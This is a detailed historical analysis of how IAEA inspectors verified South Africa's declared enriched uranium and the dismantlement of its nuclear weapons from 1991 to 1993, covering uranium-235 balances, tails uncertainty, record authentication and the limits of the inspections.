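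De Klerk's speech overstated how complete the dismantlement was. He said that South Africa had fully dismantled the deterrent before it joined the NPT. Stumpf calls the work "essentially complete" by the end of June 1991, but some of the uranium stayed at Armscor until September. The claim about hardware was also too strong. Armscor had destroyed or ruined the sensitive parts by the day of the speech, but according to Albright it kept destroying less important parts into 1994. Officials destroyed the last policy documents on the day of the speech.

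De Klerk also denied that South Africa had obtained nuclear weapons materials or technology from another country. Albright reports that the AEC had acquired a small stock of tritium, a form of hydrogen that can increase a bomb's yield, from Israel and other sources in the mid-1970s. AEC officials said that their weapons research did not use it. The denial can be true only if "weapons material" means material that went into the weapons.

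The speech is also the best evidence for why de Klerk spoke when he did. He complained that the local and international press regularly took up charges against South Africa, and that the charges were "beginning to take on the dimensions of a campaign". He had some interest in presenting his critics as campaigners, but a president who wanted credit for voluntary openness had little reason to mention growing pressure.

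Outsiders had suspected for years that South Africa had a bomb, but suspicion alone had not made the government talk, and Pabian found the announcement something of an anticlimax. While the weapons existed, this uncertainty had helped the government, whose strategy depended on it. Once South Africa had joined the NPT and asked the IAEA to accept its list of uranium, the same uncertainty worked against it. Other governments probably became more wary in March 1993, when North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty after a dispute over its own declaration.

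The secret was also becoming harder to keep because about a thousand people had worked on the programme, and by early 1993 the government was negotiating a transition that would probably bring the ANC to power. A new government could have questioned the staff and searched any remaining files. De Klerk could still choose the date and wording of an admission, and by March Armscor had destroyed most of the secret designs that disclosure might have put at risk.

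The expectation of exposure therefore best explains when de Klerk gave the speech. It explains less well why he also opened the sites and records to the IAEA, since simply confirming the reports would have answered the newspapers. He more likely made the wider offer to protect the international acceptance that South Africa had begun to win by joining the treaty, which doubts about its uranium now threatened.

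## How inspectors checked that no enriched uranium was missing

The doubts about South Africa's uranium came from a calculation that the IAEA began in late 1991, more than a year before de Klerk's speech. Inspectors could check directly that the declared uranium existed by sampling and measuring it. In the second half of 1992 they took inventory at all the plants at nearly the same time, which made it hard for an operator to show the same uranium in two places. By September 1993 the IAEA had sent 22 missions and carried out more than 150 inspections of individual sites.

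Weighing the declared HEU could not reveal any that South Africa had left off the list. A separate team of senior IAEA staff therefore calculated how much HEU the pilot enrichment plant should have made and compared the result with the declared stock.

### The uranium-235 balance

*Vérification du nucléaire en Afrique du Sud*, the French edition of a 1995 article by Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, describes the team's two checks. The team first compared the declared stocks with recorded production, imports and use, and found that they agreed. It then compared the uranium-235 in the natural uranium fed into the enrichment plants with the uranium-235 in everything that came out, and found that the two amounts did not match.

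The second comparison extends the simple balance of feed, product and tails, because in a real plant some uranium also ends up in waste and some escapes. The full balance is therefore

feed mass × its uranium-235 fraction = the sum of mass × uranium-235 fraction for enriched uranium, tails, waste and losses

or, in symbols,

F·x(feed) = Σ P·x(product) + T·x(tails) + W·x(waste) + L·x(losses).

The equation has a Σ because the plant made batches at many different enrichments. If inspectors know every term except the amount of HEU, they can solve for it and subtract the amount the country declared. A positive remainder means either that a measurement was wrong or that HEU is missing. Inspectors can't tell which from the calculation alone, so the IAEA calls such a remainder only an apparent discrepancy.

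The team had good information about some of these terms and very little about others.

| Term | What the team had | What it had to reconstruct |
|---|---|---|
| Feed | Feed registers, and the known composition of natural uranium | Periods when the plant ran on something else, such as depleted uranium |
| Enriched uranium | Measurements up to the safeguards standards of the time, and most of the material itself | HEU that the AEC had blended into reactor fuel or fed back into the plant |
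| Tails | The cylinders in storage | The average uranium-235 content |
| Waste | Drums of filters, scrap and residues | The contents of the drums |
| Uranium stuck in equipment (hold-up) | Dismantled and partly dismantled machinery | The amount still inside |
| Losses | Technical reports from the plant's lifetime | Gas lost in chemical reactions, including the 1979 accident |

Some of these gaps would have been good places to hide HEU. For example, the AEC blended some of its HEU with weaker uranium to make fuel for the Koeberg power station. Cochran (1994), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*, calculates that making a tonne of Koeberg fuel by blending HEU with natural uranium would use 28.4 kilograms of 90 per cent HEU. That amount contains nearly 26 kilograms of uranium-235, so an operator who falsely claimed to have blended one extra tonne of fuel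 could conceal the loss of about a bomb's worth of material. The team audited the fuel plants for this reason, and the IAEA reported in 1992 that the plants' books matched both the declared stock and the recorded transfers.

The inspectors also checked whether the enrichment plants had secretly used enriched uranium as feed. In 1981 South Africa had imported low-enriched uranium outside safeguards. Uranium enriched to 3 per cent contains about four times as much uranium-235 as natural uranium, so a plant fed with it could make far more HEU than inspectors would calculate from its feed registers. South Africa withheld the shipping documents to protect its suppliers, so the team analysed samples instead and found no evidence that the imported uranium had gone into either enrichment plant.

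The same uranium-235 could also be counted twice. According to Cochran, the AEC later took the HEU out of the first device and ran it through the pilot plant again to clean it and raise its enrichment. Uranium run through the plant again appears twice in the product records unless someone subtracts the repeat.

### Hundreds of tonnes of tails

The tails caused most of the difficulty. Suppose a plant has left 300 tonnes of tails, and its operators estimate that they contain 0.45 per cent uranium-235 on average, or 1,350 kilograms. If the true average is 0.46 per cent, the tails contain 1,380 kilograms. The error of 0.01 percentage points would make 30 kilograms of uranium-235 appear to be missing.

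The IAEA measures such errors against the significant quantity, roughly the amount of material with which it can't rule out that someone could make a bomb. For HEU this is 25 kilograms of contained uranium-235. In the example, a measurement error too small to matter to a fuel company could hide the loss of a significant quantity of HEU, or make it look as if one were missing when nothing was. Critics consider even 25 kilograms too lenient. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats an argument that the figure should be about an eighth of that, or some 3 kilograms. South Africa's own gun-type design used far more, about 55 kilograms of HEU per device.

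The errors in the real case were much larger than in the example. Cochran, who worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, used figures that the AEC had released and took the total weight of the pilot plant's tails, about 371 tonnes, from a source he does not name. The tails' average uranium-235 content was 0.456 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.071 percentage points. Multiplying the weight by that standard deviation gives 263 kilograms of uranium-235, and the usual margin of two standard deviations gives 526 kilograms, the figure the AEC published. (The abstract of Cochran's article gives 256 kilograms, but his text and the arithmetic both support 526.) The margin of error was therefore about 21 significant quantities.

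Inspectors calculate the HEU by subtracting the uranium-235 left in the tails from the amount in the natural uranium, so an error in the tails figure becomes a proportionally larger error in the HEU estimate. Natural uranium contains 0.711 per cent uranium-235 and the tails contained 0.456 per cent, so the plant had extracted 0.255 percentage points. An uncertainty of 0.071 percentage points is about 16 per cent of the tails figure but 28 per cent of the amount extracted. When Cochran also allows for tails from starting up the plant and making reactor fuel, the uncertainty in the weapons HEU rises to about 35 per cent, or 70 per cent at two standard deviations.

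Better measurements were hard to get later. Stumpf says that more than 270 cylinders of tails contained far more uranium-235 than all the HEU did, and that the AEC, which saw little value in the tails, had neither mixed nor accurately analysed the contents. Cochran counts some 600 cylinders, and neither explains the difference. He says that workers filled each cylinder in layers, typically five or six, and that the uranium-235 content of the tails varied over the years from 0.2 to 0.6 per cent. Uranium hexafluoride is solid at room temperature, so a scraping from the top layer might differ widely from the layers below. To get a representative sample, technicians would have to heat each cylinder until the contents melted and mixed.

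South Africa probably neglected the tails because the plant's managers cared about their product and ignored their waste. The same managers had refused to interrupt production so that staff could drain equipment and measure what was inside. Jodi Lieberman, in Sokolski's *Nuclear Weapons Materials Gone Missing* (2014), wonders whether the neglect was deliberate, meant to leave just enough uncertainty for inspectors to accept. This is unlikely, because the neglect went back to the 1970s, when the government was refusing inspections of the plant and had no reason to prepare for an audit. The AEC also kept detailed operating records that no rule required, and these were much more useful to inspectors than tails measurements alone would have been. The AEC calculated its own yearly figures for missing material for financial purposes, but the IAEA team considered them too uncertain to use.

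### Fifteen years of records

Since the tails could not show whether enriched uranium was missing, the team tried to reconstruct the pilot plant's operations from its start-up in 1974 to its closure in 1990. There were too many records to check line by line, so the inspectors tested the overall consistency of records chosen at random, then studied in detail the periods when production had fluctuated. Output had changed when the plant shut down after the 1979 accident, when engineers installed better separating elements, when the plant switched to low-enriched uranium for Koeberg, and when it ran briefly on depleted uranium. These periods made good tests because each change should have shown up in several sets of records.

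Electricity consumption was one of the more useful cross-checks. An enrichment plant needs a lot of power to push gas through its stages, so someone who hid several months of production would also have to hide the electricity it used. But the figures went back only to 1980, so they did not cover the HEU that the plant made before the 1979 accident, which went into the core of the first device.

One inspector, whom the PNNL transcript calls only Rich, recalls having to recreate "15 years with hand calculators". In 1992 the team reported that the transfer records, operating records and declared production agreed with one another.

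Agreement would have meant little if the records had been fabricated in 1991, so the IAEA tested whether they were authentic. Perricos says it had never done this with such records before. South Africa would not let the originals leave the country but allowed the team to take samples. The FBI and agencies from other countries dated the paper and ink and presented their findings in Vienna. They had all reached the same result. Rich says he had never doubted the records. As he studied them, he began to recognise the habits of the people who had filled them in, and he did not think anyone could fake that.

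Dating the ink rules out a forgery from 1991, but not a false entry made in 1983. The best evidence against a false entry is the lack of a motive. In 1983 the pilot plant was a secret military supplier closed to all inspectors, and its shift workers needed accurate logs to run it. The government might have kept a second, false set of books as a precaution, but no one has produced any sign of it.

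The team also made many measurements of the enriched and depleted uranium, some by dissolving small samples in a laboratory and others by detecting radiation from outside a container. Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, describes another check in Sokolski's volume. Making uranium metal leaves behind slag that contains calcium or magnesium, and the amount of slag should match the amount of metal, so a country that hid some of its metal would also have to hide the corresponding amount of slag.

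The waste was harder to check. Perricos remembers thousands of drums on a hill at Pelindaba, full of filters, scrap and uranium deposits at various enrichments. The inspectors wanted to measure some of them to get a rough figure for the balance. Proper sampling required choosing drums at random, which sometimes meant getting to the last drum in the last row, and the hill had cobras and pythons. He says people did the best they could. The estimate of waste in the first balances was therefore only approximate.

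### What the plant could have made

In their other test, which did not depend on the contents of the old cylinders, the inspectors estimated how much HEU the pilot plant could have produced. For each day of the plant's life, they looked up which separating units were working, how much uranium went in and at what enrichment, and how much product and tails came out. They used this information to estimate the plant's possible output and compared the total with South Africa's declaration. If the plant could have made much more HEU than South Africa declared, the inspectors would have had to ask where the rest had gone.

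The inspectors first had to learn how the plant worked. South African scientists had developed the process themselves, and the IAEA had never inspected a similar plant. The AEC gave them copies of several thousand records, along with technical reports on problems specific to the plant's gas mixture and construction materials, such as uranium lost in chemical reactions.

These reports mattered because the result depends heavily on how badly the plant performed. Engineers measure the separating a plant does in separative work units. The Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website, draws on a 1997 book by David Albright and colleagues to put the plant's actual performance closer to 10,000 units a year than to 20,000. Enriched material was collecting on the filters, and some of the separated uranium was mixing again inside the plant. At 10,000 to 15,000 units a year, according to the same account,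 the plant could make 60 to 90 kilograms of 93 per cent HEU annually. At 20,000 units, the same arithmetic gives about 120 kilograms. Over the roughly nine years that Cochran counts as production for weapons, the difference between 10,000 and 20,000 units a year comes to more than 500 kilograms, which is more than all seven of South Africa's planned bomb cores together.

An inspector who trusted the plant's nominal capacity could therefore have concluded that half a tonne of HEU was missing. South Africa had to show that the plant really had been that inefficient, and it did so with documents the plant's engineers had written while trying to fix it. These reports are fairly convincing evidence, since nobody in the 1980s gained anything by exaggerating the faults of a plant they were responsible for.

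The capacity test and the uranium-235 balance use different methods, so an error in the tails would not affect both equally. But the evidence for both came largely from the AEC, and skilfully falsified operating logs could have misled the inspectors on both checks. Dating the ink and paper was therefore important.

### From a discrepancy to a consistent account

In its September 1992 report, the IAEA suggested that poor measurement of the tails might explain the apparent discrepancies at the two enrichment plants. The agency found no evidence that the inventory was incomplete, but it was easy to read too much into this finding. Inspectors can truthfully say that they have found no evidence of missing material even when there is a discrepancy whose cause they have not proved.

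The IAEA did not publish the size of the gap. According to Baeckmann and colleagues, its direction was worrying because it could mean that some uranium-235 was missing from the inventory. In July 1993 the AEC's Stumpf said in Washington that the margin of 526 kilograms was more than five times the actual discrepancy, which must therefore have been below about 105 kilograms of uranium-235. Cochran guesses that it was above 88 kilograms, because otherwise the AEC would have claimed a factor of six, but he admits that it could have been smaller. He equates the gap to about two weapons of South Africa's type. However, a small error in the estimate for the tails could explain the gap. If the tails contained 0.484 per cent uranium-235 on average instead of 0.456, the whole 105 kilograms would be in the cylinders, and this difference is less than half of one standard deviation.

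Team members returned to South Africa four times over the following year. They questioned AEC officials and re-examined the records of particular runs and shutdowns, especially the records of HEU that workers had recovered from the plant after it closed. In September 1993 the IAEA reported that this work had substantially reduced the pilot plant's discrepancy. The agency thought it "reasonable to conclude" that the amount of uranium-235 in the plant's products and tails was consistent with the feed, and that the amount of HEU the plant could have made was consistent with what South Africa had declared.

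According to the IAEA, South Africa's initial report in 1991 already included the HEU from the weapons, and the 1993 comparison was with the amount in that report. *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, the Belfer Center's online introduction to Heinonen's chapter, instead attributes the 1993 finding to the addition of previously unreported HEU from the weapons, which would mean the 1991 list was seriously incomplete. Heinonen's wording probably confuses the material, which South Africa reported, with the material's history, which it left out.

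The IAEA had given the semi-commercial plant lower priority because it was designed to make only low-enriched uranium, but the explanation for the discrepancy there is some of the best evidence in the investigation. Baeckmann and colleagues report that inspectors modelled the plant's operation day by day and found a period when the operating records showed far more uranium-235 going into the tails store than the accounting records did. The accountants had entered the amount the tails were supposed to contain, while the operators had recorded something closer to the actual amount. Inspectors then analysed samples from the stored tails and found that the operators were right. Correcting the accounts removed most of the discrepancy. South Africa also corrected a few minor errors and omissions in its initial report, and by early 1995 the IAEA officials considered the balance satisfactory.

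At that plant, the missing uranium-235 was in the tails. The AEC was making the same claim about the pilot plant, which had the same owner and similarly weak accounting for tails. The result doesn't prove that claim, but it makes it considerably more believable. Before the result was published, Cochran had objected that better measurements were just as likely to widen a gap as to close it. He was right statistically, but in the one case where the inspectors described such a test in detail, the measurements closed the gap.

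Lieberman, by contrast, argues that the IAEA reached its 1993 verdict without a complete balance, because nobody had properly weighed or analysed the tails. She writes that managers in the IAEA's safeguards department later objected to this, that South Africa then had to measure about 600 cylinders, and that the cylinders held much more HEU than the team had first thought. She cites no source for this episode. Tails do not contain HEU, so she presumably means uranium-235. If the episode happened as she describes, it casts doubt on the procedure behind the 1993 verdict but supports South Africa's explanation of where the uranium-235 had gone.

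Checking the waste took much longer. According to Heinonen, the stores held tens of thousands of drums of mixed military and civilian waste. Workers opened each drum, recorded its contents and measured the uranium with a special scanner. Uranium stuck inside the old machinery was even slower to account for. Inspectors could measure it precisely only after workers had washed out the equipment and collected the liquids and sludge, so for years the balance relied on estimates. Heinonen says the dismantling, cleaning and re-examination of waste took well over a decade. He concludes that a complete account of every event is unlikely, but that the IAEA was eventually able to say it had no reason to think the inventory incomplete.

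### How much HEU there was

South Africa has never published the quantity of enriched uranium, so outsiders have had to estimate it. Their estimates are easy to misread because the figures measure different things.

Cochran starts from the 371 tonnes of tails. He subtracts 37 tonnes for the two periods when the plant was starting up and delivered no product, with an uncertainty of 16 tonnes because he had to guess how long those periods effectively lasted. He also allows for the fuel made for SAFARI and Koeberg. He infers from the remaining tails that the plant made about 843 kilograms of 90 per cent HEU for weapons, and subtracts the discrepancy to get 735 kilograms, give or take 53.

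In the abstract of his article, he presents those 735 kilograms as what South Africa produced, but in the text he describes them more carefully as what it presumably reported to the IAEA. This matters because the margin of 53 kilograms does not include the uncertainty in the tails. His own best figure for the amount actually produced is 758 kilograms of uranium-235, with a margin of 526. An earlier version of his study, which Lieberman quotes, gave 731 kilograms where the article has 735, with a margin of 24 instead of 53.

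| Estimate | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Albright (1994) | About 400 kg | HEU enriched above 80 per cent |
| Cochran, production | 843 ± 52 kg | HEU made for weapons, as 90 per cent HEU, if the AEC's average for the tails is exact |
| Cochran, declaration | 735 ± 53 kg | HEU reported to the IAEA, as 90 per cent HEU |
| Experts cited in 2019 | About 800 kg | All HEU placed under safeguards, at any enrichment |

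The last figure comes from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2019), which notes that the exact amount is still classified. Cochran's figure is similar but not directly comparable, because he converts everything to 90 per cent enrichment and the other experts do not. If half of the 800 kilograms was enriched to about 90 per cent, in line with Albright's estimate, and the rest to about 45 per cent, like the SAFARI fuel, the stock would contain roughly 540 kilograms of uranium-235. That is well below the 662 kilograms that Cochran estimated South Africa had declared. If the later figures are right, his estimate was probably too high.

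Later counts of the stock do not help much. Birch and Smith (2015), in *US unease about nuclear weapons fuel takes aim at a South African vault*, report that roughly 485 pounds (220 kilograms) of the weapons HEU remained in a vault 25 years after the plant closed. South Africa had already used some of the HEU to make medical isotopes, and nobody can calculate from the remainder how much the plant had made.

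### What "consistent with" rules out

The IAEA called the declaration consistent with the evidence, meaning that the two agreed within the margin of error. A declaration that was slightly too low would also have been consistent with the evidence. On Cochran's figures, a government that wanted to keep back 25 kilograms of uranium-235 out of about 660 would have had to understate its production by about 4 per cent, or about 230 grams a month over nine years. The uranium-235 balance was far too imprecise to reveal this, and an estimate of what a leaky and unreliable plant could have produced was unlikely to be much more precise.

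Hiding a large amount would have been much harder. A hundred kilograms was more than a year's production at the rates Albright and colleagues estimated. To conceal it, someone would have had to falsify a year or more of feed, product and operating logs in the handwriting of the people who kept them, make the electricity figures match, and dispose of tens of tonnes of extra tails. The inspectors therefore had strong grounds to believe that South Africa had not hidden a second arsenal. They had weaker grounds for ruling out that a single bomb's worth was missing, and relied more on the records appearing genuine and the people who explained them appearing honest.

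## How inspectors checked that the weapons had been dismantled

De Klerk said in his speech that none of South Africa's nuclear devices still existed, which gave the inspectors another claim to test. By the time the IAEA team came to check this in April 1993, Armscor had nearly finished dismantling the weapons and destroying their documents.

Nobody had previously asked the IAEA to check that nuclear weapons had been dismantled. A short note written during the visits, *South Africa: New IAEA Role Developing*, points out that even in Iraq the agency had needed help from nuclear-weapon states to interpret what it found. In the PNNL conversations, Perricos, who led the team, says, "We hadn't seen a nuclear weapon." Kelley thinks the IAEA was well able to account for the uranium but not to verify the weapons.

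South Africa had dismantled its weapons before the inspectors arrived, so the inspectors could not count them or watch technicians take them apart. They had to use the remains to show both that the weapons had existed and that they were gone. They made three main visits between late April and mid-August 1993, with about 12 people each time. Most of the team worked on the uranium. Kelley, the one IAEA employee with clearance to see weapon designs, estimates that the fieldwork took about 30 person-days for the weapons themselves and hundreds for the uranium.

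### South Africa's own procedure

The dismantling committee that Stumpf chaired consisted of senior officials from the AEC, Armscor and the defence force. The Nuclear Weapon Archive reproduces its instructions, which list seven tasks. The committee was to take the devices apart, return their uranium to the AEC, clean Armscor's factories and convert them to other work. It was also to destroy all the hardware and technical information, close the pilot enrichment plant and advise the government on when to join the NPT. None of the tasks was to keep evidence for outside inspectors, which is unsurprising because the government meant to keep the project secret.

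Stumpf says the committee had detailed safety and security procedures ready before work on the first device began in July 1990. According to the IAEA, staff sorted the non-nuclear parts by how much each would reveal about the design. They were to break the sensitive parts down into raw material or harmless pieces, or cut and melt them, and to detonate the explosive parts. Armscor recast the uranium as ingots and kept them in a vault at Circle, on shelves designed to prevent an accidental chain reaction. It began sending the ingots back to the AEC on 14 March 1991.

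South Africa kept the rest of the hardware longer. Kelley writes that Armscor kept the weapons intact except for their uranium until 1993, as a hedge in case the government wanted to restart the programme. Albright, quoted by the Nuclear Weapon Archive, says the destruction of many of the remaining parts began in 1992. On either account, South Africa still had most of the pieces of its weapons when it joined the NPT. It could not have used them without the uranium, which was under IAEA inspection from September 1991 and which Armscor would have had to cast and machine again. But de Klerk claimed that the weapons had been fully dismantled before South Africa joined, and keeping these parts is a more serious exception to that claim than the few weeks' delay in returning the last uranium.

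The two insiders also disagree about how much the auditor, Wynand Mouton, checked. Stumpf says that Mouton audited the entire process. Kelley says that Mouton mainly checked the removal and return of the uranium, and did not oversee the "haphazard" destruction of the other parts or the destruction of the technical documents. Kelley is more convincing because he saw what was still lying in the workshops and had no part in the dismantling to defend. By his account, Mouton certified the programme as destroyed on 23 March 1993, only six days after de Klerk had ordered the destruction of the documents. Mouton's certificate is therefore useful evidence about the uranium but weak evidence about anything else.

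### Following the uranium to Armscor and back

The inspectors' most important check on the weapons was an audit of the HEU that had passed between the AEC and Armscor. The AEC's accounts recorded what it had sent and what it had received back. Armscor's dismantling records listed the uranium parts removed from the weapons, in enough detail for the inspectors to match them to the AEC's entries. If Armscor had kept a core, the AEC's accounts should have shown more HEU going out than coming back. The IAEA concluded that all the HEU supplied to the programme had been returned and was under safeguards when the agreement took effect.

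Armscor had also processed HEU into uranium-aluminium alloy for the SAFARI reactor's fuel. The team audited those transfers separately and reached the same conclusion. Without this audit, a bookkeeper could have hidden missing weapons metal by recording it as reactor fuel.

The audit was also the best test of how many weapons there had been. An eighth device of South Africa's type would have needed about 55 kilograms of HEU, or roughly seven to eleven months of the pilot plant's output at the rates Albright and colleagues estimated. To hide it, someone would have had to leave that uranium out of both the transfer records and the AEC's production figures. Both checks relied on the AEC's books, so they were not fully independent, and the production estimate alone was too imprecise to rule out a single extra core.

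The inspectors had much less information about natural and depleted uranium, which the programme had used in experimental devices. Neither the AEC nor Armscor had recorded how much went into the programme. Officials explained that they had considered it an ordinary metal with little nuclear significance or financial value. The inspectors measured the returned material and found that it agreed with summary records, but they could not compare it with the amount originally supplied. The IAEA reported only that nothing suggested "substantial amounts" were missing.

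A discovery at Somchem, an ammunition plant near Cape Town, makes the officials' explanation easier to believe. Kelley recalls that inspectors found engineers there studying the use of depleted uranium to pierce armour. The AEC had been casting and machining the metal for them, outside safeguards and without telling higher authorities. Neither the inspectors' guide from Armscor nor the Department of Foreign Affairs had known about the work, and the news embarrassed them both. This uranium could not have fuelled a bomb, so the gap did not hide a weapon, but the discovery shows that the people answering for South Africa's declaration did not know about all the uranium work in the country.

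### Log books and numbered parts

Armscor had kept what the IAEA calls "build-history" log books for the completed weapons and experimental devices. According to Kelley, the papers for each weapon covered its manufacture, departures from specification, maintenance and destruction. He says Armscor preserved them to give outsiders tangible evidence of the programme.

The inspectors compared these log books with brief handwritten lists of the component systems that technicians had removed from the deliverable weapons. They also compared them with the surviving hardware, which still carried identification numbers, although some of it had already been partly destroyed. Each numbered part should appear in one weapon's log book, and the list for that weapon should show that technicians had removed the system the part belonged to. The IAEA found the numbers consistent with the records.

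Perricos remembers spending about four days in a vault surrounded by paper. He could not read the records, which were in Afrikaans, so he brought a Norwegian colleague who had lived in Mol, a Dutch-speaking town in Belgium. Dutch is closely related to Afrikaans.

The match between the part numbers and the log books is good evidence that the five deliverable weapons had existed and that Armscor had taken them apart. Faking it would have required parts whose numbers fitted log books covering years of work. The comparison tested whether the declaration was correct, but it could not reveal an extra weapon whose log book and parts South Africa had kept out of the vault. To check that the declaration was complete, the inspectors had to go back and account for the uranium.

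It also left out one of the six completed devices. South Africa told the team that it had kept no record of dismantling the 1979 demonstration device or the experimental ones, or of destroying their components. The uranium audit covered the demonstration device's core, but the inspectors had to rely on South Africa's account and whatever pieces survived for its other parts.

No one can now repeat the comparison, because the records that made it possible were burned. They could have helped someone rebuild the weapons, so the team recommended that South Africa keep the archive for three months, in case of further questions, and then destroy it. Perricos describes burning truckloads of the papers in the desert, though he admits that nobody could rule out copies. His own notes went into a safe in the Director General's office, and he does not know what happened to them. Kelley reports that the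 IAEA lost its day-to-day files on the visits in the late 1990s, found some in 2008 and then destroyed those too.

### Sites, samples and interviews

South Africa gave the team a provisional list of places connected with the programme, and the team added others. Besides the main factories, inspectors saw a high-security vault built for nuclear devices inside an army ammunition depot at Roedtan, and a disused coal mine at Witbank where the first device had been stored temporarily. They also visited Gouriqua on the south coast, where the AEC had planned a reactor that could have made plutonium but had done little more than prepare the site. At the Alkantpan firing range, they looked into some test shots with depleted uranium and found no apparent link to the weapons.

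The IAEA reported that South Africa had arranged access to every facility the team asked to visit. Kelley describes an exception at one of them, Somchem. The hosts showed the team a publicity film about the plant, and the team recognised a tube-winding technique that also suits gas centrifuges, another kind of enrichment machine. They asked to see the workshop, and South Africa refused. The IAEA's statement is accurate if "facility" means a whole site, but a reader would not guess from it that South Africa had kept inspectors out of part of one.

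The team took hardly any environmental samples, which are traces of material from surfaces or equipment that can show what people once handled there. Kelley reports only one result, from a metal fragment that inspectors collected on military land near Potchefstroom. Armscor had tested explosives there, supposedly without any nuclear material, but a laboratory found slight traces of HEU on the fragment. If South Africa had used HEU in explosive tests, its account of the programme would have been wrong.

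The inspectors asked about the Potchefstroom work without revealing that they had found faint contamination. Their hosts explained that technicians had machined the metal parts on lathes at Circle that had also shaped HEU. This explanation was consistent with the contamination, and it was more persuasive because the hosts did not know about the finding. The episode also suggests that the team could have learned more from wider sampling, especially in buildings that Armscor had cleaned.

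The interviews started badly, because many team members had come from Iraq and expected to be lied to. Kelley says the mood changed within a day or two. Staff from the AEC and Armscor then explained each phase of the programme, including what they would have built next if de Klerk had not ended it.

The answers were less open on one subject, a double flash that an American satellite recorded over the South Atlantic on 22 September 1979. Such a flash is the usual sign of a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere. If South Africa had exploded a device that day, it had built at least one that it had not declared. Senior officials repeated, almost word for word, that South Africa had never used information from any nuclear test in its programme. This wording did not rule out a test, although officials privately denied carrying one out. The enrichment records were better evidence. According to Kelley,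 they indicated that South Africa probably did not yet have enough HEU for a test.

### Machine tools and the meaning of "destroyed"

Much of the equipment used to make the weapons was ordinary industrial machinery, and the IAEA did not ask South Africa to scrap it. Armscor decontaminated the machine tools that had shaped uranium and explosives, and made them available for commercial work. The IAEA kept checking some of this equipment for years. For the computerised test equipment, it had only the authorities' statement that they had destroyed the special software. Kelley is sceptical of this, writing that the engineers in charge of the dismantling gave little or no attention to computers and computer codes, and spent little time on the AEC's records.

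The hardware raised the question of how thoroughly a part must be damaged before it counts as destroyed. The IAEA team gave South Africa a working definition with three alternatives:

- nobody could any longer measure or reproduce the part's critical dimensions;
- nobody could any longer recognise what it was for;
- restoring it would be no quicker or cheaper than designing or building it again.

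The alternatives are not equally strict. Kelley says that Armscor cut up the steel gun barrels so that they were unusable but kept the pieces, which could have served as models for a new programme. An engineer could still have recognised and measured the pieces, so they could count as destroyed only under the last test. The team apparently wanted more than that, as it recommended completely destroying any remaining parts, photographs and drawings that revealed important dimensions, and pointed out examples.

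The two shafts at the Vastrap test site could not be cut up, so the IAEA and South Africa agreed to treat them as useless once reopening them would be harder or more expensive than making new ones. Kelley gives their depths as 391 and 215 metres and their width as 0.9 metres, a total volume of about 385 cubic metres. Armscor drew up a plan that included the IAEA team's suggestions and began work in June 1993. After some practical difficulties, it completed the job between 26 and 30 July while inspectors watched. Workers filled the shafts with sand and cast plugs of reinforced concrete at several levels. Trucks had to bring the sand from Upington, despite the dunes around the site, because the site lay in a nature reserve.

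Team members returned on 11 August and agreed that the shafts were useless. Birds and rodents had run across the concrete cap on one shaft while it was wet, and South Africa had photographed the cap. Their tracks served as an accidental seal, because anyone who secretly replaced the cap would have had to copy them.

The standard worked well for the shafts because drilling a new hole would be easier than boring through concrete plugs in a pipe less than a metre wide. However, South Africa could still have drilled a new shaft, and the first had taken about 13 months to build.

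### The finding of September 1993

The IAEA reported to its General Conference in September 1993. Its firmest finding was about the uranium, as the audit "indicated that all of the HEU" provided to the programme had been returned to the AEC. On the weapons as a whole, it said its findings were "consistent with the declared scope of the nuclear weapons programme". It found no indication of any remaining sensitive components that South Africa had not made useless or converted to commercial or peaceful use.

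Stumpf later described this as a positive verdict on the completeness of the destruction, which is a stronger claim than the IAEA made. One of the team's objectives was to assess whether South Africa's account of the programme was complete and correct, but the team did not certify in its report that it was either.

The IAEA said that it had no information suggesting that any undeclared facilities existed. The weight of that statement depends on what the agency was able to learn. The team chose some of the sites it visited, and Kelley says that an American expert had briefed it beforehand on the places and activities known to the United States, in somewhat more detail than published sources gave. A hidden workshop would have had to escape the notice of both the inspectors and American intelligence, and it would have had little uranium to work with unless some was missing from the accounts.

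## What South Africa kept closed

Kelley writes that before the 1993 visits, the inspectors agreed not to investigate the foreign help South Africa had received or the military systems that would have delivered the weapons. The IAEA did not mention either restriction in its public report that September, which referred to the government's stated policy of "full transparency".

### What the inspectors agreed not to ask

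The restriction on foreign help covered equipment, documents, computer codes, materials and foreign experts. South Africa had been under a United Nations arms embargo since November 1977, and some of the people and companies that had evaded sanctions were still in the country. Anything they told an inspector might have led to their prosecution. South Africa restricted information about delivery systems to protect ordinary military secrets, because it had only recently stopped fighting in Angola and still worried about a new threat.

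Kelley considers both restrictions reasonable and says they did not stop the team from resolving its questions. People occasionally ignored them in private conversation. Kelley helped carry out the arrangement, so his view needs checking against what the team was trying to establish.

Information about delivery systems could have given inspectors another check on the number of weapons, though it had little bearing on whether any uranium was missing. Kelley writes that South Africa designed its devices to fit either an aircraft bomb or a missile warhead. If Armscor had ordered a dozen bomb casings for a programme of seven devices, inspectors would have wanted to know why. At Advena they saw a building meant for fitting advanced weapons to their delivery systems, but they could not ask about the systems. Kelley later concluded from his work in Libya that inspectors should treat nuclear weapons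 and missiles as connected programmes. By that standard, the restriction weakened the inspections in South Africa.

The restriction on information about foreign help was potentially more serious. Foreign drawings or machine tools could not have given South Africa an extra bomb without extra uranium, and the inspectors had checked how much uranium the country's own plants could have enriched. But enriched uranium or a finished weapon bought abroad would not have appeared in those plants' production records.

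The IAEA had already faced a similar problem in 1992, when South Africa withheld the shipping documents for its imported uranium. The IAEA told its members about this. The imports included the low-enriched uranium of 1981, depleted uranium, and some natural uranium for the pilot enrichment plant. The AEC's records supported its account of what it had done with the low-enriched uranium. But a shipping document would have given the inspectors evidence from outside the AEC of how much had arrived. Without it, they had to rely on the AEC's figure.

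A few unrecorded tonnes of enriched uranium could have made a large difference to HEU production. At Cochran's average of 0.456 per cent uranium-235 in the tails, a tonne of uranium enriched to 3 per cent would yield about 28 kilograms of 90 per cent HEU, or half a South African bomb core, while a tonne of natural uranium would yield less than 3 kilograms. The missing documents left a gap in the evidence, but a secret shipment would have had to go undetected in both the team's sampling and the plant's operating records.

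### The evidence on Israel

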